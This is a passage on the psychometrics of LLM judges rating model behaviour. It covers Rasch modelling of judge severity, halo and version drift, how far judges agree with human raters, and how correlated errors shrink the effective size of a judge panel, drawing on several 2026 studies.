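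Human raters can drift through practice or fatigue, and this drift is hard to detect. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford's *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* tested detection methods on simulated ratings, and the chance of finding practice or fatigue effects exceeded 50% only when the effects were very large. An LLM judge that scores each transcript in a new conversation cannot tire or compare one transcript with the last, but its scores can still change when the provider updates the model.

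### Why a correlation misses severity

A correlation ignores a constant gap between raters, as in the earlier example of two raters who differed by two points. It uses only each score's distance from that rater's own average, divided by that rater's standard deviation, so it also misses compression. If a judge halves every score's distance from its average, its standard deviation also halves and the correlation stays the same.

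Suppose people give four transcripts flattery scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1.00, but the judge's average is 1.5 points lower, and it gives a 5 to the transcript that people scored 8. These differences would lower weighted kappa, but you can't tell from a low kappa whether a judge is strict, compresses the scale or makes random errors.

### The many-facet Rasch model

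The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989, estimates the severity of the raters and the level of what they rate at the same time. It describes the odds that a rater chooses category k instead of the category just below it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

- θ is the level of the construct in the transcript, here how flattering the reply is.
- δ is the difficulty of the item, meaning how hard it is to get a high score on a particular criterion.
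- ρ is the severity of the rater.
- τ_k is the threshold for category k, meaning how hard it is to move up from the category below.

All four are on the same scale, and its unit is the logit. Suppose a transcript has a θ of 1.2, the criterion has a δ of 0.2, and the thresholds for categories 2 to 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Rater A has average severity, with a ρ of 0, and rater B has a ρ of 1. For the step from 3 to 4, A's log-odds are 1.2 − 0.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1.65. B's log-odds are −0.5 and the odds are 0.61. One logit of severity always divides the odds of the higher category by about 2.72. Working through all the steps gives the probability of each score:

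| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A (severity 0) | 0.5% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 3.87 |
| Rater B (severity 1) | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 3.00 |

The same difference in severity produces a smaller gap in scores near the end of the scale. For a transcript with a θ of 3.2, the averages would be 4.79 and 4.48, a gap of only 0.31 points, because the scale has little room left above A's score.

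Once the model has estimated θ, it can predict the score that a rater of average severity would give. Psychometricians call this score a fair average. If only B had scored the first transcript, the transcript's fair average would be 3.87, not 3.00. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) uses fair averages from 12 raters as the reference scores for second-language essays.

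The model can also detect compressed use of the scale if each rater has separate thresholds. A rater who favours the middle has widely spaced thresholds, since a transcript must be very flattering to get a 5 and very restrained to get a 1. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a page in the manual for the Rasch program Facets, recommends this approach for finding raters who overuse the middle or the extremes.

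### Assumptions and misfit

The model assumes that all the criteria in an analysis measure one construct, so a team could combine several criteria for flattery but should analyse caution separately. The model also assumes that two ratings are unrelated once θ, δ, ρ and τ are known. Halo breaks this assumption, because a rater's general impression affects several ratings at once.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add that the standard model assumes all raters are equally consistent and all items are equally good at separating high from low levels. It also assumes each rater's severity is constant, regardless of what the rater is scoring or what came before. Their extended model relaxes these assumptions and lets the previous subject influence the next score.

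The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) explains that when data fit a Rasch model, the estimates for examinees do not depend on which raters or tasks they got. Common, more flexible models that let items differ in how well they discriminate between examinees lose this property. Some Rasch researchers therefore treat poor fit as a sign of a problem with the items or raters, rather than adding parameters to accommodate it.

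The analyst checks fit by comparing each rating with the one the model predicts. Rater A's expected score for the first transcript is 3.87, with a standard deviation of 0.88. A score of 2 would be 2.1 standard deviations too low, which squares to about 4.6. The average of these squares over all of a rater's scores is called outfit. Infit is a weighted version that is less sensitive to a few very unexpected scores. Both should be close to 1, and a common acceptable range is 0.5 to 1.5. A high value means the rater is erratic, while a low value means the scores vary less than the model predicts, often because the ratings are not independent.

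### Why raters must share transcripts

Suppose rater A scores models 1 to 5, rater B scores models 6 to 10, and B's scores average a point lower. B may be stricter, or models 6 to 10 may flatter less. We can't tell which from the ratings, because adding the same amount to B's severity ρ and to the flattery level θ of every model B scored leaves θ − ρ unchanged.

Having two raters per transcript does not help if A and C score the first five models and B and D score the rest, because the two halves still share no raters. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) therefore calls for overlap between raters across the whole data set, as well as several ratings per output. The simplest solution is to have every rater score a common set of transcripts. With LLM judges, a team can usually have every judge score every transcript.

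### Twelve LLM judges and 2,377 student essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, is the most thorough test of these effects in LLM judges so far. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each essay gets up to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, an older public collection in which two trained people rated every essay. Each judge scored each essay three times, and the study cost about $460.

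Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, although the timestamp showing this comes from the author's own files. The human ENEM scores came from essay-correction websites that do not document their raters. The missing documentation makes the judges' distance from the human standard uncertain, but it does not affect the distances between judges.

On ENEM, the average scores of the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, with a 95% interval from 212 to 226. The correlations with human scores, meanwhile, all fell between .47 and .56. Six of the judges show how little the two have to do with each other:

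| Judge | Average minus human average | Correlation with human scores | Typical error | Typical error without the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | 243 | 153 |

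The typical error is the root mean square difference from the human score. The last column is calculated from the published figures, since the squared error is the squared average difference plus the remaining variance. Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation of the twelve judges, but its scores are further from the human ones than Nova 2 Lite's. Sonnet 4.6 has the largest error before the average difference is removed and the smallest after. A very strict judge can therefore be a good choice for a team that can calibrate it.

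Trained human raters differed much less than the judges did. In each ASAP set, the two human raters' average scores differed by no more than 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of the judges' averages was still 8 to 15 times that estimated from the human pair.

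The variance components for the ENEM totals show where the differences came from:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

If the score should not depend on which judge gave it, these figures imply a reliability of .60 for one run of one judge. Three runs of the same judge raise this only to .63, while one run from each of three judges raises it to .82. The exact shares depend partly on the sample, because Sunkavalli sampled essays by level of human score.

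Severity also varied with the quality of the essay. On ENEM, the judges compressed the range of scores, averaging 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Some of this compression is regression to the mean. Essays with very low human scores include some that got an unluckily harsh rating, so a fresh rating from anyone would tend to be higher. To reduce this effect, Sunkavalli grouped the ASAP essays by the first human rater's score and compared the judges with the second. Compression remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. Where scores are compressed, adding the same number of points to every score can't correct both weak and strong essays.

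The audit scored only student essays, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to ratings of model behaviour. Even within the audit, asking for one overall ENEM score instead of five separate ones shifted a judge's severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 human standard deviations. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges' order of severity largely unchanged (a rank correlation of .89), but rewording the English one did not (.56). In *Judging the Judges: A Rasch Analysis of Human and Large Language Model Raters*, a 2026 conference paper, an LLM's overall severity was close to a human expert's. A team measuring flattery would need to estimate severity on its own transcripts with its own rubric.

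One of Sunkavalli's preregistered hypotheses was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people, as measured by weighted kappa. The results did not support it. The largest reversal in the ranking was .029, below the .107 needed to rule out chance. The test could only have detected large reversals, so smaller ones remain possible.

### The halo result that reversed

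Sunkavalli measured halo by correlating the Rasch model's residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, across scoring criteria. The residuals are positively correlated if, for example, a judge that scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to score its argument higher than predicted. The average correlation was .26 for the judges on ENEM and .15 for the trained raters on two ASAP sets. The result passed the preregistered test for greater halo in the judges, but only by .016.

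The comparison mixed two rubrics in two languages, so Sunkavalli had the judges score the ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed all the raters together. On one set of essays, the judges' median halo was .19, compared with .36 and .47 for the two human raters. On the other set, it was .37, compared with .53 and .59. No judge exceeded the higher of the two human values on either set.

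The same human ratings showed halo between .00 and .26 when analysed alone and between .36 and .59 when analysed with the judges. Halo figures evidently depend on which other raters are included, so they are a poor basis for comparing studies. Sunkavalli ran the second check only after seeing the first result and treats the question as open.

The ENEM data also fitted the Rasch model badly. Infit values ranged from .11 to .78, which indicates that a judge's five competency scores were far from independent. This does not undermine the severity results, because every judge scored every essay and ranking the judges by their average scores gives the same order as the model.

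### New versions of the same judge

All five version changes in the audit shifted the average ENEM score by more than chance could explain:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the shift varied even within one model family, so a team cannot predict the next shift from the last. Switching the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make an unchanged group of students appear to have declined by 0.74 standard deviations. All the judges ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so changes in how the platform runs a model could account for part of a shift.

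Severity changed, and in four of the five cases so did agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa. Sunkavalli had predicted that agreement would stay level, which would have made the change in severity hard to notice. Sonnet 4 has no English scores because its provider withdrew access halfway through the study.

### What calibration and monitoring can fix

Sunkavalli tested several remedies, none of them preregistered. The simplest is to have people score a few essays, work out how far the judge's average is from theirs, and add that difference to all the judge's scores. On ENEM essays that played no part in the calibration, the typical error, averaged over judges, was:

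| Calibration | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average difference, 10 human-scored essays | 167 |
| Average difference, 30 essays | 162 |
| Average difference, 100 essays | 160 |
| Average and spread, 100 essays | 154 |
| Matching percentile ranks, 100 essays | 178 |

Sampling error explains why the gains level off so quickly. Even with the average difference removed, a judge's score is typically about 160 points from the human one. Estimating the average difference from 10 essays therefore gives a standard error of about 50 points, and combining the two (the square root of 160² + 50²) gives 168, close to the observed 167. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to about 16 points and adds almost nothing to the total. The remaining 160 points are disagreements about particular essays, which more calibration essays cannot reduce. Matching percentile ranks did worse because it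 estimates a whole curve from the same 100 essays.

With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays failed on Nova Lite's score but would have passed on the human score. Calibration on 100 essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they would have failed on the human score. With about a quarter of the results still wrong, Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

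Calibration works better for group averages because disagreements about single essays largely cancel out. Recalibrating on 100 essays at the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reduced the false decline of 133 points to almost zero on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases. A model's average flattery score is a similar quantity, but the remaining error would have to be measured again.

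The remedy tested for halo was scoring each competency in a separate call. With six cheaper judges and 125 essays, the median correlation between residuals fell from .31 to .16, with decreases for five of the six judges. This takes five times as many calls and leaves about half the measured halo. Separate calls may also change a judge's severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol asked MiniMax M2.5 the questions in a hate-speech survey one at a time instead of together, its severity changed by 0.63 logits, enough to nearly double the odds of a higher category. A team should therefore decide how many questions to ask per call before calibrating.

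To detect version changes, Sunkavalli had both versions score the same essays and tested whether the average difference was zero. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between Opus versions took about 100. Monitoring weighted kappa was less efficient: with 20 essays, it detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time, and it could not show the shift's direction or size. Comparing averages can miss a change, though, because a new version could rate some essays higher and others lower without moving the average. The team should have the old version score its anchor set, the fixed transcripts it will use for such comparisons, before the provider can withdraw that version. Comparing successive versions of a target model takes more than detecting a change in the judge, because the target may have changed at the same time.

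### Severity in ratings of hate speech

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the Rasch model to nine LLMs that rated social media comments with a ten-item hate-speech survey. More than 11,000 people had already used the survey on about 50,000 comments. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the human estimates for the comments and items fixed and estimated only the LLMs' severities and thresholds, which put the LLMs on the scale defined by the human ratings.

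A severe rater in this study is one that is reluctant to choose a more hateful category. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, so they flagged hateful features more readily. The essay judges mostly gave lower scores than people. The LLMs judged the text more harshly in both cases, even though their scores erred in opposite directions. LLMs are not always harsher, since GPT-4o was more generous than experts in the counselling study by Badawi and colleagues.

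A single severity value also hid differences between items. The LLMs applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were mostly less likely than predicted to label a comment as dehumanising or as a call for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters identified a call for genocide, but only 11% of LLM ratings did so. Severity also depended on the group a comment targeted. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected. A judge in a flattery instrument could similarly be stricter on some topics than on others, and subtracting one average would not correct for this.

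Sachdeva and Boudol then reversed the order of the questions. Four of the nine LLMs became significantly more severe. Their odds of choosing a more hateful category fell by a factor of 1.31 (MiniMax M2.5) to 1.84 (GPT-OSS 120B). These four scored lowest on a general capability index, so stronger judges may be less affected.

The thresholds revealed a fault that did not show up in the agreement statistics. Each threshold should be higher than the last, because "strongly agree" should take more evidence than "agree". The LLMs' thresholds were out of order for the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. This happens when raters skip over a category, so that it is never the most likely choice at any level of the construct. Yet Krippendorff's alpha for the violence item was a respectable .76. Raters who all use the same few categories can agree very well even when the item does not work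 as a five-point scale. The usual repair is to merge categories, as the survey's creators had done for several items after similar problems with human raters.

### Disagreement that remains after the correction

Even after correction for severity, the cases that are difficult for LLM judges differ from those that are difficult for people. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 small open-weight LLMs. They then measured how far the ratings of each summary, on each of four criteria, fell from the values predicted by the Rasch models. A large average distance indicates that raters found a case hard to judge consistently.

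Human and LLM estimates had a rank correlation of .37 for summary quality but only .09 for difficulty. Restricting the comparison to the three human experts and the seven largest LLMs raised the correlation for quality to .69 and left the one for difficulty at .09. LLM judges had the most trouble with factual consistency, where 75% of their cases counted as hard, compared with 51% for people. Coherence was harder for people, with 57% of cases counted as hard, compared with 35% for the LLMs.

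A common way to save money is to send people only the transcripts on which LLM judges disagree. These results suggest that this would miss many cases that people find difficult and send them others that they find easy. However, the largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, and a panel of leading models might disagree on more of the cases that people find difficult.

### Correcting human labels with the same model

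Human ratings are the usual standard for calibrating a judge, but people also differ in severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for a study of summarisation. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers, from 1 to 7 on each of four criteria. Three raters were relatively severe and three relatively lenient, and one of the severe raters also had a strong tendency to give scores near the middle of the scale.

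The language model T5 had the highest raw average of the models, but after the correction two models trained with human feedback came first, ahead of T5 and even the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages had misrepresented the models because some had harsher raters than others.

The new ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The analysis may explain some of the change. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model to each source, because a joint model that included the source as a facet could not be estimated. Each fit sets its own zero point, so estimates for different sources are not comparable unless something puts them on a common scale, such as fixing each rater's severity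 at one value in every fit. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept.

A team correcting human ratings of flattery should analyse all the target models together, with raters shared across models. It should also compare the adjusted ranking with the ranking by raw averages on the transcripts that every rater scored. Rater severity cannot affect the raw ranking on those transcripts, so a large disagreement would point to a problem with the analysis.

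## Whether human raters and LLM judges agree about model behaviour

Human ratings are a useful standard for calibrating an LLM judge only if people agree well enough with one another. When people rate model behaviour, they agree much better about averages over many replies than about single replies, and better about some tendencies than others. LLM judges agree fairly well with the human averages, but they share errors that using a large panel of judges does not remove.

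### Twenty-five models and five tendencies

Contreras provides the most detailed evidence, covering 25 models from 17 developers. People and LLM judges rated the models' replies from 1 to 5 on the same five statements, each describing one tendency. Responsiveness means adapting to the user and engaging with the request, deference means staying within the request and withholding judgement, and guardedness means caution and refusal. Boldness means giving original, confident answers, and verbosity means adding unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers.

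The 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 replies, about three per reply. The LLM judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Together they rated all 2,500 replies, but none rated replies from its own developer's models.

| Tendency | People on one reply (ICC) | Human average for a model (reliability) | Judges on one reply (ICC) | Human–judge correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
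| Responsiveness | .18 | .47 | .49 | .59 |
| Deference | .20 | .31 | .31 | .25 |
| Guardedness | .43 | .62 | .82 | .63 |
| Boldness | .25 | .50 | .43 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .42 | .31 | .61 | .53 |

The correlations in the last column average .51, with a 95% interval from .28 to .66. Deference is the only tendency whose own interval includes zero.

People agreed even less about single replies than their ICCs indicate, because those ICCs are for the average of about three ratings, while the judges' ICCs are for one judge. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one person's rating of a reply would have a reliability of only about .07 to .20. The judges also had four worked examples in their prompt, whereas the people, who were recruited online, had two practice items.

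Agreement about deference is poor on every measure. Contreras suggests that raters may apply different conversational norms when they decide whether a model is deferring or offering its own judgement. If so, more ratings would give a more precise average of judgements based on different norms.

### Why averages agree better than single ratings

Contreras also compared human raters and LLM judges on the same 300 replies. For guardedness, their scores correlated at .60 across single replies and .78 across model averages. For deference, the correlations were .14 and .38. These figures are probably higher than a random sample would give, because Contreras chose the replies to cover the full range of judge scores.

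A rating of one reply depends on the model's general tendency, the prompt, the wording the model happened to produce and the rater's reaction to it. The general tendency affects every rating of that model. The other influences raise some ratings and lower others, so they partly cancel out in an average.

The human averages are based on a median of 37 ratings per model. For guardedness, these averages have a reliability of .62, which by the Spearman–Brown formula means that a single rating has a reliability of about .04 as a measure of the model's general tendency. Reaching .80 would take about 90 ratings per model for guardedness and about 330 for deference.

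Those estimates assume that further ratings would be as varied as the existing ones. People rated only 7 to 19 different replies from each model, so a team with money for more ratings should spend it on rating new replies before adding raters for the old ones.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliable ratings

Noise in either set of scores weakens the correlation between them. Charles Spearman proposed a correction for this in 1904, known as the correction for attenuation:

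corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Contreras used the correction for attenuation to test whether noisy human ratings could explain why the models' questionnaire answers failed to match their behaviour. For verbosity, the questionnaire has a reliability of .994 and the averaged human ratings have a reliability of .31. The square root of their product is .56, which is the highest correlation to expect if the questionnaire measured exactly what people rated. Dividing the observed correlation of .40 by this ceiling gives a corrected value of .71. For guardedness, the ceiling is .78 and the observed correlation is −.14, so the corrected value is −.18. Noise in the ratings may therefore hide a real relationship for verbosity, but not for guardedness.

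The same correction raises the correlations between human raters and LLM judges. Dividing each correlation in the table by the square root of the human reliability gives about .95 for verbosity, .86 for responsiveness, .80 for guardedness, .78 for boldness and .45 for deference. Except on deference, the judges' averages seem fairly close to what a much larger panel of similar people would report.

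These corrected figures are rough because the reliabilities are estimates. Contreras obtained them by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings in half and correlating the two sets of averages. A reliability of .31 corresponds to a correlation of about .18 between halves, which is too small to distinguish from zero with only 25 models. If the reliability for verbosity were .50, the corrected correlation with the judges would be .75 instead of .95. The correction does not make the scores less noisy, so a team cannot use it to justify decisions about individual models.

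### When judges agree with a model's account of itself

The models' self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with the human raters'. A team that checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have concluded that it worked.

Target models' self-descriptions may match judges' ratings because the judges and target models have learned the same idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. Contreras found that obvious features of style did not fully explain the match. The correlation was .67 after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

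With 25 models, though, the evidence for a real difference between judges and people is weak. A test of .53 against .18 gives a p-value of .042, which would not be significant after correcting for the five tendencies tested. Contreras also tried a stricter test. If one underlying trait accounted for all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-description and human ratings should be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed .18 is lower, but the 95% interval for the shortfall includes zero. An earlier version of the paper rejected the single-trait explanation, but that result no longer held after Contreras corrected an error in the questionnaire scoring.

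Noise in the human ratings also accounts for some of the gap, since correcting for it raises the correlation from .18 to .26. The sample is small, too. Contreras estimates that detecting even a true correlation of .40 with 80% probability would take about 50 models, and models from the same developer provide less information than unrelated ones. The result is a good reason to include people in a validation study, but it doesn't establish that judges share a bias with the models they rate.

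### Clinicians and chatbot conversations

Agreement can be much higher when trained raters apply specific rules. VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. One language model plays the user, and another judges the conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot recognised the risk and whether it directed the user to human help.

In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians used an early version of the rubric to rate 75 conversations, and agreement was poor. The clinicians agreed with one another between 36% and 48% of the time, depending on the dimension, and the LLM judge agreed with them between 41% and 60% of the time. The judge was also far more lenient, giving the top rating, "Best Practice", in 88% of cases, compared with 46% for the clinicians.

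*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version with six clinicians and 90 conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement was .77 (Krippendorff's alpha). Agreement between the clinicians' majority rating and each of four LLM judges ranged from .77 to .82, and the judges' agreement with one another was .78.

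*VERA-MH* (2026) attributes part of the improvement to narrower questions and a rubric that leads the rater through them in order. That is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways. The six clinicians trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The first study's percentages also can't be compared with the second study's alphas.

GPT-4o, the main judge in the study, agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The clinicians had an alpha of .77 among themselves, and when Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o as one more rater, overall agreement was .76. GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians' majority rating was higher, at .81, but a majority rating is easier to agree with because it leaves out many individual mistakes.

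The overall figure also doesn't show how serious some disagreements were. When two clinicians differed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". The LLM judges missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that the clinicians' majority rated as potentially harmful, which is a high rate for a test of suicide risk. All the clinicians and nearly all the researchers worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that develops VERA-MH, so an outside replication would be valuable.

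### Refusals and interpretations

Two smaller studies show how much agreement depends on what the judge assesses. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) examined refusals that also support the user, for example by suggesting a helpline to someone who asks about self-harm. Two people and three candidate LLM judges rated 50 replies on whether they refused, used a psychological technique, referred the user elsewhere and fitted the situation. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 397B, had kappas of .57 and .61 with the two people and rank correlations of at least .90. It ranked the replies in nearly the same order as the people did but often gave different ratings.

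The judge belongs to the same model family as the assistant that wrote the replies. Barmina and colleagues chose it for its agreement with people, to rule out favouritism. But all 50 replies came from that assistant, so the check cannot show whether the judge would treat another family's replies differently. This limitation matters little for the study's main comparison, between two prompts for the same assistant, because any favouritism should affect both, but it would matter for a comparison between developers.

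Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, asked five models to say in one sentence what a speaker in a teacher interview meant. Three trained people rated each of 60 sentences. Depending on the criterion, the ICC was .49 to .55 for one person's ratings and .74 to .78 for the average of three. Overall scores from the LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation of .60, but with only five models a correlation that large could easily arise by chance. The judge and the human raters agreed on the bottom two models. One of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often produced sentences that broke off midway, which is easy to notice.

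When people and the judge disagreed over single sentences, the judge's score was sometimes lower and sometimes higher. After a speaker said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", a model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People gave this an average of 4.9 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not said so explicitly. In another case, a model turned a vague remark about being a maths teacher into a claim of extensive experience. People gave this 2.2, and the judge gave it 5.

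Han and colleagues conclude that the judge gave higher scores for literal correspondence, while people looked for intended meaning. This is partly due to the study's design, because people rated accuracy, nuance and coherence using a rubric written for the study, whereas the judge used ready-made definitions from Amazon's evaluation service. Teams comparing a judge with people should give both the same rubric, as Contreras and Bentley and colleagues did.

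### Errors that judges share

Teams often use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. The benefit depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If n judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of r, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent judges by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The panel is therefore as precise as this number of independent judges:

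effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five judges whose errors correlate at .6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Ten such judges count as about 1.6, and no number of them can count as more than 1 / .6, or about 1.7.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of .39, so the nine judges counted as 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On this task and two similar ones, Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would count as 4 to 6 independent raters.

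Better judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better:

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Average accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | .18 | 3.8 | 63% | 60.3% |
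| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | .56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | .44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| The six above and five open-weight judges | 11 | .19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The table also shows why a team shouldn't choose a panel by its effective number alone. A judge that guesses at random raises the effective number, because its errors are unrelated to anyone else's. The ten open-weight judges have the second-highest effective number but the worst majority vote, even after allowing for ties, which the study counts as wrong. But on a harder set of 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel had the most accurate majority vote, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

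The formula needs correlations between the judges' errors, which can only be identified with a trusted set of labels. Using correlations between the ratings themselves would penalise judges for agreeing on correct ratings.

Ignoring errors that judges share makes results look more certain than they are. In the most affected category of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the ten open-weight judges significantly preferred the better answers. Treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of the samples, while treating each pair as one observation gave one in 52%. A team can avoid this mistake by averaging the judges' scores for each transcript before calculating the standard error across transcripts.

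### Where shared errors come from

Judges may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data or went through similar training, but the evidence doesn't identify the cause. Hossain and colleagues found that further training on preferences slightly lowered the error correlation among three small models, from .17 to .15, so such training alone doesn't explain the high correlations among leading models. Judges also tend to fail on the same difficult items, but this explains little of the correlation. Adjusting for difficulty left the average correlation between leading judges at .47 on RewardBench and reduced it from .42 to .38 on the safety pairs.

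Choosing judges from different developers reduced shared errors only slightly in Kohli's study. The average error correlation was .44 for pairs from the same family and .39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined two families. Anand's study of answer quality found a larger benefit from mixing families, so a team should measure the correlation on its own task.

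Judges may also favour models from their own family. A larger gap between judge and human scores for related models than for others would show this, but a high score alone would not, since the related model may be better. For example, if a judge's flattery scores are 0.2 points below human raters' for other developers' models and 0.7 points below for its own developer's, the favouritism is about 0.5 points.

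As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' majority more closely on conversations with GPT-4o (alpha = .92) than on those with Gemini 3 (.71). High agreement with people about a related model is not a sign of favouritism, because systematic leniency towards that model would lower agreement. The clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o, so its conversations may have been easier to rate.

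As a precaution, teams usually exclude judges from rating their own developer's models. Contreras did this, which left ten of the 25 models with two judges and the rest with three. If the missing judge is stricter or more lenient than the others, some models gain or lose points for that reason alone. A team should therefore adjust for judges' severity before comparing the averages.

Length is another possible source of shared error. In Contreras's study, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated .87 with the number of words in the replies, compared with .44 for people, or about .79 after correcting for the unreliability of the human averages. Much of the apparent difference may therefore be noise in the human ratings, although Contreras takes it as evidence that judges rely much more on length. Length also had little to do with the judges' responsiveness ratings, correlating no more than .16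 with their scores for single replies, so a preference for length on one scale doesn't imply the same preference on another.

### Human disagreement as noise or as difference

All these comparisons treat an average or majority of human ratings as the standard. This is reasonable if people disagree because they read carelessly or the rubric is vague. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, found some evidence that vague rubrics contribute to disagreement. They had a reasoning model rate stories and other texts several times, kept the explanations that led to the same rating a human gave, and used them to write a more detailed rubric. With this rubric, LLM raters agreed more with people and with one another.

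Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the new rubric helped human raters too. A detailed rubric can also raise agreement by ruling out one side of a real dispute. If the rubric excludes all praise of a user's effort from flattery, raters who would count some of it have to set their view aside, and the disagreement disappears from the data even though no one has changed their mind.

On the opposing view, some disagreement between raters is informative, and studies should report it. If four people score one reply 5, 5, 5 and 5 for flattery and another 1, 1, 9 and 9, both replies average 5, but the raters disagree only about the second. An LLM judge that gives both replies a 5 matches the averages exactly, but its scores don't show that disagreement.

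Panels of LLM judges seem to reproduce disagreement among human raters poorly. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the spread of labels from 32 judges with the spread from large groups of people on three language tasks. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, the panel should divide in the same way. The 32 judges came about as close to the human proportions as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would on the three tasks. Adding any number of similar judges would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

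This view also affects what counts as an error. In Kohli's study, a judge is wrong whenever it differs from the majority of 100 people, even if 45 of them agree with it, so some of the shared errors may be shared minority readings. They can't all be, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7.

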